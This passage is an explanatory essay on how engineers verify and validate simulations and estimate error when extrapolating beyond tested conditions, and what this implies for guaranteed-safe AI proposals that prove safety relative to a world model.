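# Extrapolating simulations beyond their validated conditions, and what this means for verifying AI safety against world models

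## Simulation, validation and guarantees that rest on a world model

Engineers design cars, aircraft and power stations using computer simulations, which are calculations that predict how a system will behave. They rely on simulations most where nobody can run the real test. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives as examples the catastrophic failure of a full-scale nuclear containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise office block and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Engineers decide how far to trust a simulation mainly by comparing its predictions with experiments, but they often need predictions for conditions in which no one has made that comparison.

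A similar difficulty arises in AI safety. Some researchers propose to prove mathematically that a powerful AI system will keep within agreed limits of harm. Such a proof needs a formal description of the system's environment, called a world model, and its conclusions apply to the real world only as far as the model matches it. If the model leaves out something important, the system can still do damage even though the proof is valid. Engineers have dealt with this dependence on models for decades, though their models are much narrower, and they have a fairly exact vocabulary for describing it.

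### From equations to a predicted number

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) uses "simulation" to mean applying a model to produce a result, usually with some numerical error. In engineering, the model is most often a set of differential equations that describe how quantities such as pressure or velocity change over space and time. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates the steps with an aluminium rod that strikes a thick aluminium plate at high speed.

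The analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, the number that the simulation will predict and that a decision depends on. For the rod and plate, an armour designer might want the depth of penetration, while a metallurgist might want the fine structure of the metal after the blow. The choice matters because accuracy for one quantity does not carry over to another. The National Research Council points out that a model of a loaded component may predict the average stress quite reliably and the maximum stress much less so. A single figure for the model's accuracy would not cover both.

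Suppose the analyst wants the depth of penetration to within a couple of millimetres. The next step is to write down the governing equations, which here express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Hardly anyone doubts them for this purpose, but they do not determine how aluminium responds to enormous pressure, so the analyst has to add assumptions. Here the impact is so violent that the analyst treats the metal as a compressible fluid and ignores its strength. With a slow enough rod, the strength would matter and this assumption would fail, although the conservation laws would still hold exactly. The National Research Council concludes more generally that added assumptions often hold over a far narrower range of conditions than the governing equations do, and that the narrowest range limits the prediction. This limit causes much of the difficulty in making predictions for untested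 conditions.

Then the analyst supplies the inputs, such as the rod's dimensions, its speed, and tables of the metal's thermodynamic properties. Nobody can solve the resulting equations by hand, so a computer solves an approximate version on a grid of points. In the example, the rod has sunk about 0.7 centimetres into the plate when the calculation stops. A different choice at any earlier stage would have changed this figure, though some choices matter far more than others.

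### Verification and validation

A computed figure like 0.7 centimetres can be wrong because the computer solved the equations incorrectly or because they were the wrong equations. In engineering, verification checks that a computation solves its equations correctly. Validation measures how accurately a model predicts reality for a stated use, by comparing its predictions with experiment. Oberkampf and colleagues quote the engineer Patrick Roache as saying that verification "deals with mathematics" and validation "deals with physics."

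To verify a code, engineers run it on simplified problems with known answers. They also estimate the numerical error in each quantity of interest for the actual problem, because the error can differ greatly between quantities. Oberkampf and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever rigorously prove a physics code correct. They compare verification to building a legal case, in which evidence accumulates that the code has no apparent errors. This evidence does not show that the equations describe the real world, since a program can accurately solve equations that don't.

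Verification has to come before validation, because otherwise two errors can cancel. For example, a coarse grid might push the answer up while a wrong assumption pushes it down, so the simulation agrees closely with experiment despite both errors.

A toy example from the National Research Council shows the whole sequence. Someone wants to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model assumes a constant gravitational acceleration g and no air resistance, so the time to fall from height h is

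t = √(2h/g).

Verification is easy here, since one can compare the program's output with the formula. The committee pretends that nobody knows g, only that it lies between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. The time to fall 100 metres could then be anything from about 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. Timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres narrow the range for g. This is calibration, the adjustment of a model's inputs to improve its agreement with data. Finally, someone drops the ball from 60 metres and compares the measured time with the prediction of the model, which was fitted only to the lower drops. That comparison is validation, and in the example the two times agree well.

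Calibration is easily confused with validation. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, argue that calibration does not in itself estimate a model's accuracy, because it produces an altered model that someone still has to test against new data. Agreement with the measurements used in the fit is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model with the wrong physics can often match a modest set of measurements if it has enough adjustable inputs.

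### Where the uncertainty comes from

A prediction can be wrong for several reasons, and engineers try to estimate them separately because the remedies differ.

Uncertainty about a simulation's inputs is the easiest kind to handle. No batch of aluminium has exactly the properties in the handbook, and nobody knows the speed of an impact exactly. Analysts usually give each uncertain input a range or a probability distribution, run the simulation many times with different values, and see how widely the outputs spread. The National Research Council found that practitioners had concentrated on this kind of uncertainty and given substantially less attention to other kinds.

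Numerical error arises because the computer solves the equations only approximately. It replaces continuous space and time with a finite grid and finite steps. According to Roy and Oberkampf, the resulting error is often the largest of the numerical errors and is difficult to estimate in practical problems. An analyst with enough computing power can at least refine the grid and check whether the answer changes.

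Model-form uncertainty comes from the assumptions built into a model, rather than from its inputs or numerical error. Ignoring air resistance, for example, hardly matters for a bowling ball dropped from 60 metres but matters a great deal for a basketball, and a better value of g would not properly correct the error. A model can also work well for its intended use and fail under similar conditions. One standard technique for simulating shock waves replaces viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid, with an artificial term. The National Research Council notes that methods of this family accurately reproduce a flat shock in a single material but fail in various ways when the flow is more complex or involves several materials. Engineers estimate model-form uncertainty through validation, because only a comparison with reality can expose it.

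The experiment has errors too. In the bowling-ball example, a measured time falls within 0.2 seconds of the true time about 95 percent of the time, so the good agreement at 60 metres could hide a model error of a tenth of a second or so. Repeated drops would average out the random part of the timing error, but not the error from a stopwatch that runs at the wrong rate, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Gregory Westwater, an engineer at Emerson Automation Solutions, gives an example in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a conversation published by the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS. His team may find that the simulation comes within 5 percent of the measurement in eight test conditions and is 15 percent off in a ninth, and that the discrepancy disappears after two repeat tests because the fault was in the original test.

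All of these uncertainties mix randomness with ignorance, which engineers call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The National Research Council uses a stock of weapons to illustrate why the difference matters. If the factory makes one defective weapon in ten, at random, the chance that two given weapons both fail is one in a hundred. If instead the factory is perfect but the design rests on speculative science that has a one in ten chance of being wrong, each weapon still has a one in ten chance of failing. But they all fail together, so the chance that two fail, or that the whole stock fails, is also one in ten.

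Model-form uncertainty comes from ignorance in this sense. Roy and Oberkampf represent it as an interval, without treating any value inside it as more likely than another. A wrong assumption in the model is present in every run of the simulation, so agreement among a thousand runs is not evidence that the assumption is right.

### What a validation result establishes

In a conversation published by NAFEMS, William Oberkampf says that validation means assessing a model's accuracy for the quantities of interest, in the conditions for which there are experimental data. It is "not a statement of good, bad, or adequate," although people outside the field tend to hear "validated" as "approved". A validated model in this sense may be a poor one, as long as its error has been measured. Whether an error of, say, 8 percent is acceptable depends on the use, and an engineer has to judge that separately.

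Not everyone defines validation this narrowly. Oberkampf and colleagues acknowledge that the US defence community takes it to include adequacy for the application of interest. The National Research Council takes an intermediate position, describing validation as assessing whether the real quantity falls within some tolerance of the prediction, and letting the intended use set that tolerance. A clear merit of the narrow definition is that it separates a measurement, on which two competent engineers should agree, from a decision, on which they may reasonably differ.

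Oberkampf and colleagues call validation results "historical statements", meaning reproducible evidence that a model reached a given accuracy on specified problems. They add that nobody can prove a model of physics correct, only disprove it, so any claim about a new case is an inference from the old ones. The inference can be strong where people understand the process well, both physically and mathematically, but it can be quite weak for complex processes. They knew of no general method for calculating how fast it weakens.

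Engineers define two regions of conditions to describe how far they are extending a model's test results. The validation domain is the region spanned by the points where they have measured the model's accuracy. The application domain is the region where they will use its predictions. Extrapolation is prediction for conditions or quantities on which nobody has tested the model.

The 100-metre drop is an extrapolation. The good result at 60 metres is encouraging, but the National Research Council concludes that confidence in the 100-metre prediction "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner." Close to the tested conditions, it may be reasonable to expect errors of about the size already seen. Further away, those errors are a poor guide if the new conditions bring in physical effects that the model represents badly or omits, as they may. Air resistance grows with speed, so omitting it causes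 a larger error at 100 metres than at 60, where the stopwatch may be too crude to detect it. A physicist can say that the error remains small for a bowling ball, but her judgement relies on knowledge of air resistance that did not come from the tower tests.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Proposals to prove AI systems safe rely on a model in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails to. Verification here means proving something about a system's behaviour within a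 model, whereas for engineers it means checking a numerical solution. Neither task includes a comparison with reality. Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testing alone can miss serious failures, and because an AI system in use will meet situations that no test contained.

They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the model and give a simple formula for this dependence. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and there is reason to believe the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets the specification in the model, one should expect it to do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 90 percent over a thousand steps and about 37 percent over ten thousand. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that any strategy for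 safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

That reply seems right but incomplete. The formula takes ε as given, and ε is a claim about how accurately a model predicts reality, possibly in conditions nobody has tried. Engineers get such numbers from validation, and a committee of specialists found no formal way to extend one from a 60-metre drop to a 100-metre drop. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that in many cases the world model will also have to cover human behaviour.

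## Where a simulation has been tested and where it is used

Predicting a 100-metre drop from tests at up to 60 metres extrapolates in only one condition, height. Most engineering predictions involve many conditions, which makes it much harder to tell whether a new case is close to the tested ones.

### Tested points and the gaps between them

A validation experiment fixes a value for every input to the model, including the system's dimensions and materials and the loads, temperatures and flows acting on it. In the conversation that NAFEMS published, Oberkampf describes each experiment as a single point in a space that has one axis for each input. Nine tests of a valve whose model has 20 inputs give nine points in a 20-dimensional space, and engineers have measured the model's accuracy only at those points.

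Westwater asks Oberkampf whether tests at room temperature, 400 and 800 degrees Fahrenheit validate a model for the whole range in between. Oberkampf counts the intermediate temperatures as part of the validation domain, but he warns against assuming that accuracy is constant across it. Every model's approximations hold better in some conditions than in others. A formula that assumes a beam bends only slightly gets less accurate as the load grows, and a model of smooth flow fails once the flow becomes turbulent. If the flow becomes turbulent at 600 degrees, an engineer with tests at 400 and 800 could badly misjudge the model's error near 600.

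Inside the validation domain, engineers have no need to interpolate between the measurements, because they can run the model at the new condition. What they interpolate is the model's error. Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf (2002), in *General Concepts for Experimental Validation of ASCI Code Applications*, write this error as

e(x) = y(x) − y*(x),

where y(x) is the experimental result in conditions x and y*(x) is the model's prediction for the same conditions. At a tested point the error comes from a subtraction, and everywhere else someone has to infer it. They were writing about simulations for the US nuclear stockpile, whose conditions of use are often impossible to reproduce in an experiment.

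Trucano and colleagues also want some experiments to look for the conditions in which a code stops being good enough. This seems like good advice, though such experiments are probably hard to fund. If every test succeeds, engineers learn that the model's limit lies somewhere beyond the tested conditions, but not where.

### How testing and use can overlap

The application domain, where engineers will use the predictions, may lie inside the validation domain, partly overlap it, or lie outside it. When it lies inside, engineers can estimate the error of a new prediction from the errors at the tested points around it. In *Uncertainties in Predictions of Material Performance*, King, Arsenlis and colleagues consider the path to an error estimate clear in this case, but much less clear when the domains do not overlap at all.

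When the tested conditions only partly overlap with the conditions of use, some of a model's predictions fall within the tested range and others are extrapolations. Suppose engineers have tested a model of a seal up to 400 degrees, but the seal will run at up to 500. The tests cover most of the seal's working life, but predictions for the hottest hours, when it is most likely to fail, are extrapolations. An average accuracy for the whole application would hide this. According to NAFEMS, the standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers call for extra uncertainty or new experiments when calculations go beyond the tested region.

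The difficult part is deciding how much extra uncertainty to add. The methods engineers use to extrapolate a measured error beyond the tested conditions each rely on their own assumptions, and King and colleagues say the uncertainty grows differently depending on the model and the situation.

### A softball from 100 metres

The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) shows that the boundary of a validation domain can be hard to define even in a very simple problem. The committee returns to its 60-metre tower, adding a basketball and a baseball to the bowling ball, to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. It has no data for softballs at any height, or for any ball dropped from above 60 metres, so the prediction extrapolates in both ball type and height.

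Air resistance matters for the lighter balls, so the model now includes it. For a sphere of radius R and density ρ, falling at speed v through air of density ρₐ, the usual drag law gives the acceleration as

dv/dt = g − (3 C ρₐ / 8Rρ) v².

Here C is a friction coefficient with no units. The committee again treats g as only roughly known, and it allows C to be anywhere from 0.2 to 2. It then narrows both ranges using twelve measured drops: three each for the basketball and the baseball, from 20, 40 and 60 metres, and six for the bowling ball, from 10 to 60 metres. The timing error again has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The committee uses the model with the narrowed ranges to compute an interval for the softball's drop time from 100 metres.

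Whether to trust the interval depends on how one defines the model's tested region. A conservative definition includes only basketballs, baseballs and bowling balls dropped from 10 to 60 metres, so an engineer who adopts it would not rely on the interval for a softball, even at 40 metres. A more liberal definition plots the three tested balls on a chart of radius against density and includes any ball inside the triangle they form. The committee says one could argue that the softball lies inside this triangle. Even the liberal definition excludes a golf ball, which lies outside the triangle.

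The model itself offers some support for the liberal view. Radius and density appear in the drag law only as the product Rρ, so the model predicts the same motion for any two balls with the same product. Going by regulation sizes and weights, the product is roughly 10 kilograms per square metre for a basketball, 19 for a softball and 25 for a baseball, so the softball falls between two balls that have been tested. The extra height also matters less than it seems. If C is 0.5, a typical value for a sphere, the softball reaches about 27 metres per second by the end of a 100-metre fall, which is within the range already tested because the bowling ball reaches over 30 from 60 metres.

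But balls differ in ways the chart leaves out. The National Research Council notes that the friction coefficient depends on a ball's smoothness and speed, whereas the model uses one value of C for every ball and every drop. A softball with a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would land about 0.4 seconds sooner, which is four times the standard deviation of the timing error. An engineer can vary the density in the model to see how much it affects the drop time, but she can't do this for texture, because the model has no input for it. The committee asks whether a rubber basketball would fall like a leather one, and says that without more experiments the answer has to come from expert judgement or some other source.

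The accuracy the decision requires also matters. The committee points out that the wide initial ranges for g and C might already be enough if someone only needs the softball's time to within 2 seconds, or needs to know whether it exceeds 10 seconds. An error of 0.4 seconds from the wrong texture would then be harmless. But if the decision depended on a few tenths of a second, the softball's position inside the triangle would give little assurance that the prediction was accurate enough.

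### Why "inside" loses its meaning

The triangle on the chart is a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a given set of points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. With two inputs, "inside the convex hull of the tests" works tolerably well as a definition of "inside the validation domain". It also seems a natural definition for more inputs, because a convex hull is defined the same way in any number of dimensions. Real analyses can have hundreds of inputs, and King and colleagues mention that the 2008 licence application for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository considered 392 uncertain inputs.

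Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, studied points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. They proved that, as d grows, the probability that every point lies outside the convex hull of the others approaches 1, provided that the number of points stays below about

2^(d/2) / d.

A new test condition drawn in the same way is another such point, so it almost certainly falls outside the hull of the earlier ones. For 100 inputs, the formula gives 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion. An engineer with fewer random tests than that should expect the next random condition to be an extrapolation, even though it comes from the same ball as the tests.

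Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this theorem to argue that machine-learning systems almost never interpolate in the hull sense. They state it as a sharp threshold on the number of points, above which a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull, but the proof doesn't establish that. Above the threshold, a few of the trillions of points probably lie inside the hull of the rest, which is little evidence that the next one will. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out the chance that a single new point falls inside. In high dimensions it is close to e^(−x) when the number of points is about (d/2x)^(d/2). For an even chance with 100 inputs, this limiting formula gives about 10⁹³ points, far more than the number of atoms in the observable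 universe. Misstating the theorem therefore made the case of Balestriero and colleagues look weaker than it is.

The explanation is that the volume of a high-dimensional shape concentrates near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes. In a 100-dimensional ball, 63 percent of the volume lies in the outermost 1 percent of the radius, so a random point is usually near the edge, in a direction that no earlier point has covered.

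Engineers more often have a range for each input, so the space of inputs is a box rather than a ball, and they may test at its corners. This considerably reduces the number of tests needed. *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, by Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid, showed that randomly chosen corners begin to enclose most of the box once there are about 1.213^d of them, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that is still about 240 million tests. Enclosing the whole box would require testing all 2¹⁰⁰ corners.

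The effect appears in real data at much lower dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained image-recognition network to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers, then kept a random subset of the numbers. With 10 numbers per picture, 90 percent of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. That share dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30.

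Since such networks still classify new pictures well, they concluded that falling outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will fail. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of this. He found that most test samples do lie inside the hull of the training samples in the last hidden layer of typical networks, the final internal stage before the output. But he also found that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion, so the two sides agree on what matters for engineers, which is that hull membership is a poor guide to failure.

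Neither result is a good reason to be confident about extrapolating a simulation. The test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, and were ordinary members of them even when they fell outside the hull. Engineers usually extrapolate because the application is deliberately different from the tests, such as hotter, faster or longer-lasting, so the networks' success with new pictures of a familiar kind is weak evidence that such extrapolation will work.

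If only a few inputs affect the model's accuracy, engineers can judge nearness on those inputs and ignore the rest. Choosing them takes knowledge of the physics. The National Research Council suggests describing the space partly by physical regime, such as whether the system undergoes a phase change like melting or whether turbulence affects the quantity of interest. If a part melts and the model doesn't include melting, the prediction is unreliable however close the inputs are to a tested point. When Westwater asks how to judge whether a condition is close enough to the validation domain, Oberkampf asks what "close" means in a space of many dimensions and offers no formula. NAFEMS says elsewhere that no single metric yet shows how far is too far.

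### From parts to whole systems

Engineers also extrapolate when they test the parts of a system and predict the behaviour of the whole. They often have to, because tests of complete systems are expensive and sometimes impossible. King and colleagues illustrate this with a hierarchy of problems for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at several times the speed of sound. The lowest level covers single physical processes, such as hot gas flowing over a simple shape or heat moving through a solid. The level above combines processes, such as the wearing away of the missile's heat-resistant coating and the flow of heat into the metal beneath. A higher level covers the complete heat-protection subsystem, which interacts with the structure, and the top level is the whole missile.

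Engineers can validate the model of each process against experiments at the bottom level. Those experiments may not match the conditions the part meets in flight, so using the model there may require ordinary extrapolation. But the processes also affect one another. As the coating wears away, it releases gas into the surrounding flow, which changes how the flow heats the coating. A test of dry flow over a solid surface leaves out this interaction. A model could therefore be accurate for every part at flight temperatures and speeds and still be wrong about the missile because it omits a coupling. Checking that the flight conditions lie within the convex hull of the tested conditions would not reveal the omission, because the coupling is not an input variable.

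King and colleagues expect the uncertainties of physics-based models to extrapolate reasonably well over small steps up the hierarchy, but warn that new physics or unexpected couplings could appear over large ones. Experience with similar systems is probably the best guide to whether a step is small or large, and there is less of it for a new design.

### Ageing metal in nuclear reactors

Reactor materials have both problems. Neutrons knock atoms in a metal out of place, and over decades this changes the metal's structure and strength. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom has been knocked loose. Some operators want to run existing reactors for 80 years, and some advanced reactor designs would expose materials to much higher doses than today's reactors do.

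King and colleagues say that one neutron experiment at these doses can take up to seven years, including the time for the sample to become less radioactive and be examined. Existing neutron facilities can't reach the highest doses in a reasonable time. Beams of ions, which are electrically charged atoms, cause damage 100 to 1,000 times faster than neutrons and can deliver a high dose in days. At a thousand times the reactor's rate, 80 years of damage would take about a month.

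The ion tests therefore reach the right dose at the wrong rate, while the neutron tests run at a rate much closer to the right one but stop at too low a dose. The application needs a high dose at a low rate, and no experiment combines the two. An engineer who checked dose and rate separately could find each within its tested range and miss this gap.

King and colleagues divide the prediction into two steps. They use "scaling" for connecting the ion tests with the neutron tests, two validation domains that don't touch, and "extrapolation" for going on to neutron doses for which there are no data. Scaling has the advantage of measurements at both ends. If a model reproduces the ion results, and then the neutron results when only its inputs change (the rate, the temperature, the type of particle), this is real evidence that it contains the important mechanisms. The evidence is much weaker if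 someone has to readjust the model's internal parameters for the neutron case.

Even if the scaling succeeds, it doesn't settle what happens at high doses. Neutrons also turn some atoms into other elements and alter the metal's chemistry while the damage accumulates. Ion beams can sometimes produce a structure very similar to the one a reactor produces, but other properties differ significantly. Specialists know about these processes and can try to include them in the model. King and colleagues worry more about a mechanism, or a coupling between mechanisms, that causes no visible disagreement between the model and experiments at the doses tested so far. Statistics can't detect it at those doses, so King and colleagues rely on independent specialists to review whether the model contains all the relevant physics.

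They also recommend that engineers keep checking the model against real reactors as they age, as hurricane forecasters revise a storm's predicted track when new observations arrive. Each comparison shortens the remaining extrapolation and may reveal missing physics. But forecasters learn the storm's actual track within days, while a reactor's operator has to decide whether to run it to age 80 well before any of its metal is that old.

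## Carrying a model's measured error to new conditions

A reactor operator who has to decide now still needs to estimate how wrong the model could be at age 80. King and colleagues describe four procedures engineers use to do this.

### Fitting the parameters and trusting the rest

According to King and colleagues, the most common procedure is to calibrate the model and ignore model-form uncertainty. The analyst runs the calibrated model at the new conditions and reports the spread of the results as the uncertainty. The analyst is assuming that the model contains all the essential physics, so only its parameters can be wrong.

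King and colleagues illustrate the risk with an object dropped from each of the first six floors of a tower. An analyst wants to predict the drop times for floors 7 to 10, which haven't been built yet. The model's times are consistently too short, and calibration can't remove the difference. If she extrapolates anyway, her uncertainty range for the upper floors misses the times an experiment would give.

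The analyst in that example can see the mismatch, but calibration can also hide it. Suppose a baseball falls exactly as the drag law in the last section predicts, with g at 9.81 and a friction coefficient of 0.5. It takes 2.08, 3.03 and 3.82 seconds to fall 20, 40 and 60 metres. An analyst who leaves out air resistance and fits g to these three times gets 8.55, which is within the range of 8 to 12 that the National Research Council started from. Her model reproduces every time to within 0.08 seconds, less than the standard deviation of the timing error, so she has little reason to doubt it. For 100 metres it gives 4.84 seconds, with a 95 percent range of about 0.18 seconds either way, but the ball takes 5.21 seconds.

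The low value of g makes up for the missing drag at the tested heights, but not above them. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) reports the same effect in simulated data, where calibration absorbed most of a frictional loss that the model left out. It also suggests a partial remedy: checking the fit separately in different parts of the tested range. In one case, where a weak error was confined to a third of the range, testing that third detected the error in 53 percent of trials, against 27 percent for testing the whole range. But the parameters were fitted to all the data, so the error also disturbed the fit elsewhere, and tests sometimes rejected the model where it was correct.

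### Fitting a discrepancy term

An analyst who can see a systematic mismatch may prefer to model it. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard method in 2001. They write a measurement z in conditions x as

z = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e,

where η is the simulation with parameters θ, ρ is a scaling factor, e is the measurement error, and δ is a discrepancy term, which represents the difference between the model and reality. The analyst estimates θ and δ from the data, then adds the fitted δ to the simulation's output when she predicts a new case. According to King and colleagues, the method suits problems with plenty of data, a discrepancy larger than the measurement error, and some reason to believe that δ keeps the same form in the new conditions. That last requirement is the difficult one, since the data in hand can't confirm it.

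Most analysts represent δ by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves in which the errors at nearby conditions are similar. A common choice makes the correlation between the errors at x and x′ equal to

exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²),

where ℓ is a length that the analyst sets or estimates. Two lengths away from a test, the correlation is already below 2 percent. Further out, the correction returns to whatever average the analyst assumed beforehand, often zero, and the uncertainty band settles at a width that depends on her other assumptions. The tests no longer have much influence on either.

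The National Research Council tried a simpler discrepancy term on its falling balls. It kept the model without air resistance and corrected it with

drop time = simulated drop time + α × drop height,

where α depends on the ball's radius and density. The corrected model fits the basketball and baseball much better than the original. However, a real ball stops accelerating once air resistance balances its weight, and the committee points out that the corrected model produces no such constant terminal velocity. Differentiating the formula shows why. The predicted speed after a fall of h metres is

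1 / (1/√(2gh) + α),

which keeps rising for as long as the ball falls. Strictly, it creeps towards 1/α, but this limit is a by-product of a fit at low heights and has no connection with the ball's real terminal velocity.

The table compares the imaginary baseball's true drop time with the predictions of three fits to the same three drop times.

| Fit to drops from 20, 40 and 60 m | g (m/s²) | α (s/m) | Largest error in the tests | Time from 100 m | Time from 300 m |
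|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, g fitted | 8.55 | none | 0.08 s | 4.84 s | 8.4 s |
| g fixed at its true value, α fitted | 9.81 | 0.0049 | 0.04 s | 5.01 s | 9.3 s |
| g and α both fitted | 11.06 | 0.0087 | 0.01 s | 5.12 s | 10.0 s |
| Actual fall, with drag | 9.81 | none | none | 5.21 s | 11.4 s |

The correction helps at 100 metres, where fitting both g and α cuts the error from nearly 0.4 seconds to less than 0.1. At 300 metres the same fit is off by 1.4 seconds. It predicts a ball moving at 48 metres per second and still accelerating towards a terminal speed of 115, while the real ball levelled off at about 33.

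The best fit to the tests also has the wrong gravity. A true g with a small correction and a false g with a larger one both match the measured times well within the timing error, so the data can't distinguish them. The National Research Council therefore advises treating parameters fitted alongside a discrepancy term as tuning values, not as estimates of physical constants. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) lists ways to reduce the confusion, such as measuring more than one output. For the baseball, measuring the speed at 60 metres would help, because the three fits predict different speeds there (32, 29 and 28 metres per second). The true speed is 27.

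The council concludes that a discrepancy term can improve predictions between the tested points, and that it may extrapolate well beyond them "if one is lucky".

### Extrapolating the error by regression

Roy and Oberkampf prefer to add a model's error to the uncertainty of each new prediction, and they object to adjusting the model to hide it. The analyst measures the error at each tested condition, fits a line through the errors, and extends the line to the new condition. She then takes the upper end of a prediction interval, a range that should contain a new measured error with a stated probability, such as 95 percent.

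Suppose a model's error is 1.0, 1.4, 1.3, 1.9 and 1.9 percent at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where x might be a pressure or a load. The best straight line through these errors is 0.81 + 0.23x. The upper 95 percent limit at a condition x is

0.81 + 0.23x + t s √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S),

where n is the number of tests, x̄ is their average position and S is the sum of their squared distances from it. The scatter about the line, s, is 0.17, and t is a statistical multiplier that grows as the number of tests shrinks. With five tests it is 3.18.

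At x = 3, in the middle of the tests, the limit is about 2.1 percent. At x = 15, the line has risen to 4.3 percent and the last term under the square root has grown from zero to 14.4, so the limit is about 6.4 percent. This increase is sensible, but it accounts only for uncertainty about where the straight line lies. The calculation assumes that the error keeps growing in a straight line up to x = 15, three times the highest tested value.

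The five errors don't show that. A quadratic curve fits them slightly better than the line and is almost straight over the tested range. Using the quadratic raises the upper limit only from 2.1 to 2.6 percent at x = 3, but from 6.4 to about 38 percent at x = 15. King and colleagues reproduce a diagram in which a linear and a quadratic fit look identical over the data and then diverge completely beyond it. Here, the choice of curve matters far more than the scatter in the measurements, and the analyst has to base that choice on knowledge of why the model is wrong.

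Roy and Oberkampf demonstrate the full procedure on a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 kelvin it may condense and damage the equipment. A single simulation gives a temperature of 85.3 kelvin. The starting temperature of the air varies randomly from run to run, while the effective radius of the tunnel is between 0.13 and 0.14 metres, depending on whether the slow layer of air along the walls is smooth or turbulent.

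They choose ten radii from this range and, for each one, run the simulation with 100 random starting temperatures. Each set of runs gives a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the final temperature is at or below any given value. The region enclosed by all ten curves is a probability box, which gives a range of probabilities for each temperature. The box's width reflects the analyst's ignorance of the radius, and the slope of its edges reflects the random variation in starting temperature.

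Next they compare the model with measurements, invented for illustration, at pressures of 7, 10 and 12 megapascals. They measure the error as the area between the simulated and measured cumulative curves, which they call the area validation metric, and get 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 kelvin. Extending a straight line through these errors to the working pressure of 20 megapascals gives 2.30 kelvin, plus or minus 0.97, so they take the upper value of 3.27 kelvin and widen the box by that much on both sides. After they add another 0.86 kelvin for numerical error, the probability that the air falls below 80 kelvin could be anything from zero to 25 percent. They advise heating the air more.

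This is much more informative than the single figure of 85.3 kelvin, but the 3.27 is fragile. It is small because the three errors happen to lie almost exactly on a line. Swapping the errors at 10 and 12 megapascals would change each by 0.09 kelvin, but would raise the upper limit to about 8 kelvin. The fitted error also shrinks as pressure rises and would reach zero at 58 megapascals, where nobody would expect the model to be perfect. The flow along the walls was smooth in all three tests, but at 20 megapascals it may be turbulent. The range of radii allows for the turbulent layer's effect on the width of the tunnel, but a line through three smooth-flow errors can't reveal any other error that turbulence causes.

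Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that their method doesn't apply when the tests measured a different quantity from the one of interest, or when most of the data come from distantly related systems. Intervals can also become wide when they are combined. The National Research Council gives the example of a system of 15 components, each with a probability of failure between 0.002 and 0.007. If any one failure stops the system, the worst-case range for the whole is 0.03 to 0.10, which may be too wide to help a decision. Treating the 15 probabilities as independent and evenly spread over their ranges narrows this to 0.060 to 0.070. But if the components share a flaw, as the weapons in the council's other example might, the probabilities aren't independent and the narrower range is falsely precise.

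The area metric also discards the direction of the error. The invented readings at 10 megapascals average 82.4 kelvin, so the model runs too hot, which is the dangerous direction. Romero (2018), in *Real-Space Model Validation and Predictor-Corrector Extrapolation applied to the Sandia Cantilever Beam*, keeps the direction and carries the correction through the physics. His example is a beam fixed to a wall at one end, whose free end sinks under a load P by

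D = 4PL³/(EWH³),

where L, W and H are the beam's length, width and height and E is the stiffness of its material. If test beams bend 5 percent further than predicted, the analyst can lower E by about 5 percent and rerun the model for the new case. She runs the original model too, and uses both results to set bounds on the correction that widen as the prediction moves further from the tests.

For a longer beam, the correction then grows in proportion to the bending, which is reasonable if the material really is softer than she thought. But if the cause was a slightly loose clamp at the wall, the extra movement would grow with L² while the bending grows with L³. Doubling the length would then halve the error to 2.5 percent, and the correction would be twice as large as it should be. Romero says these corrections do not repair the physics and will not extrapolate perfectly.

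Romero's earlier paper, *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, also requires the analyst to carry the uncertainty of the validation experiment into the prediction, which seems right for any of these methods. Otherwise, a careless experiment with wide error bars would make it easier to call a model validated without making its predictions look any less certain.

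### Comparing rival models

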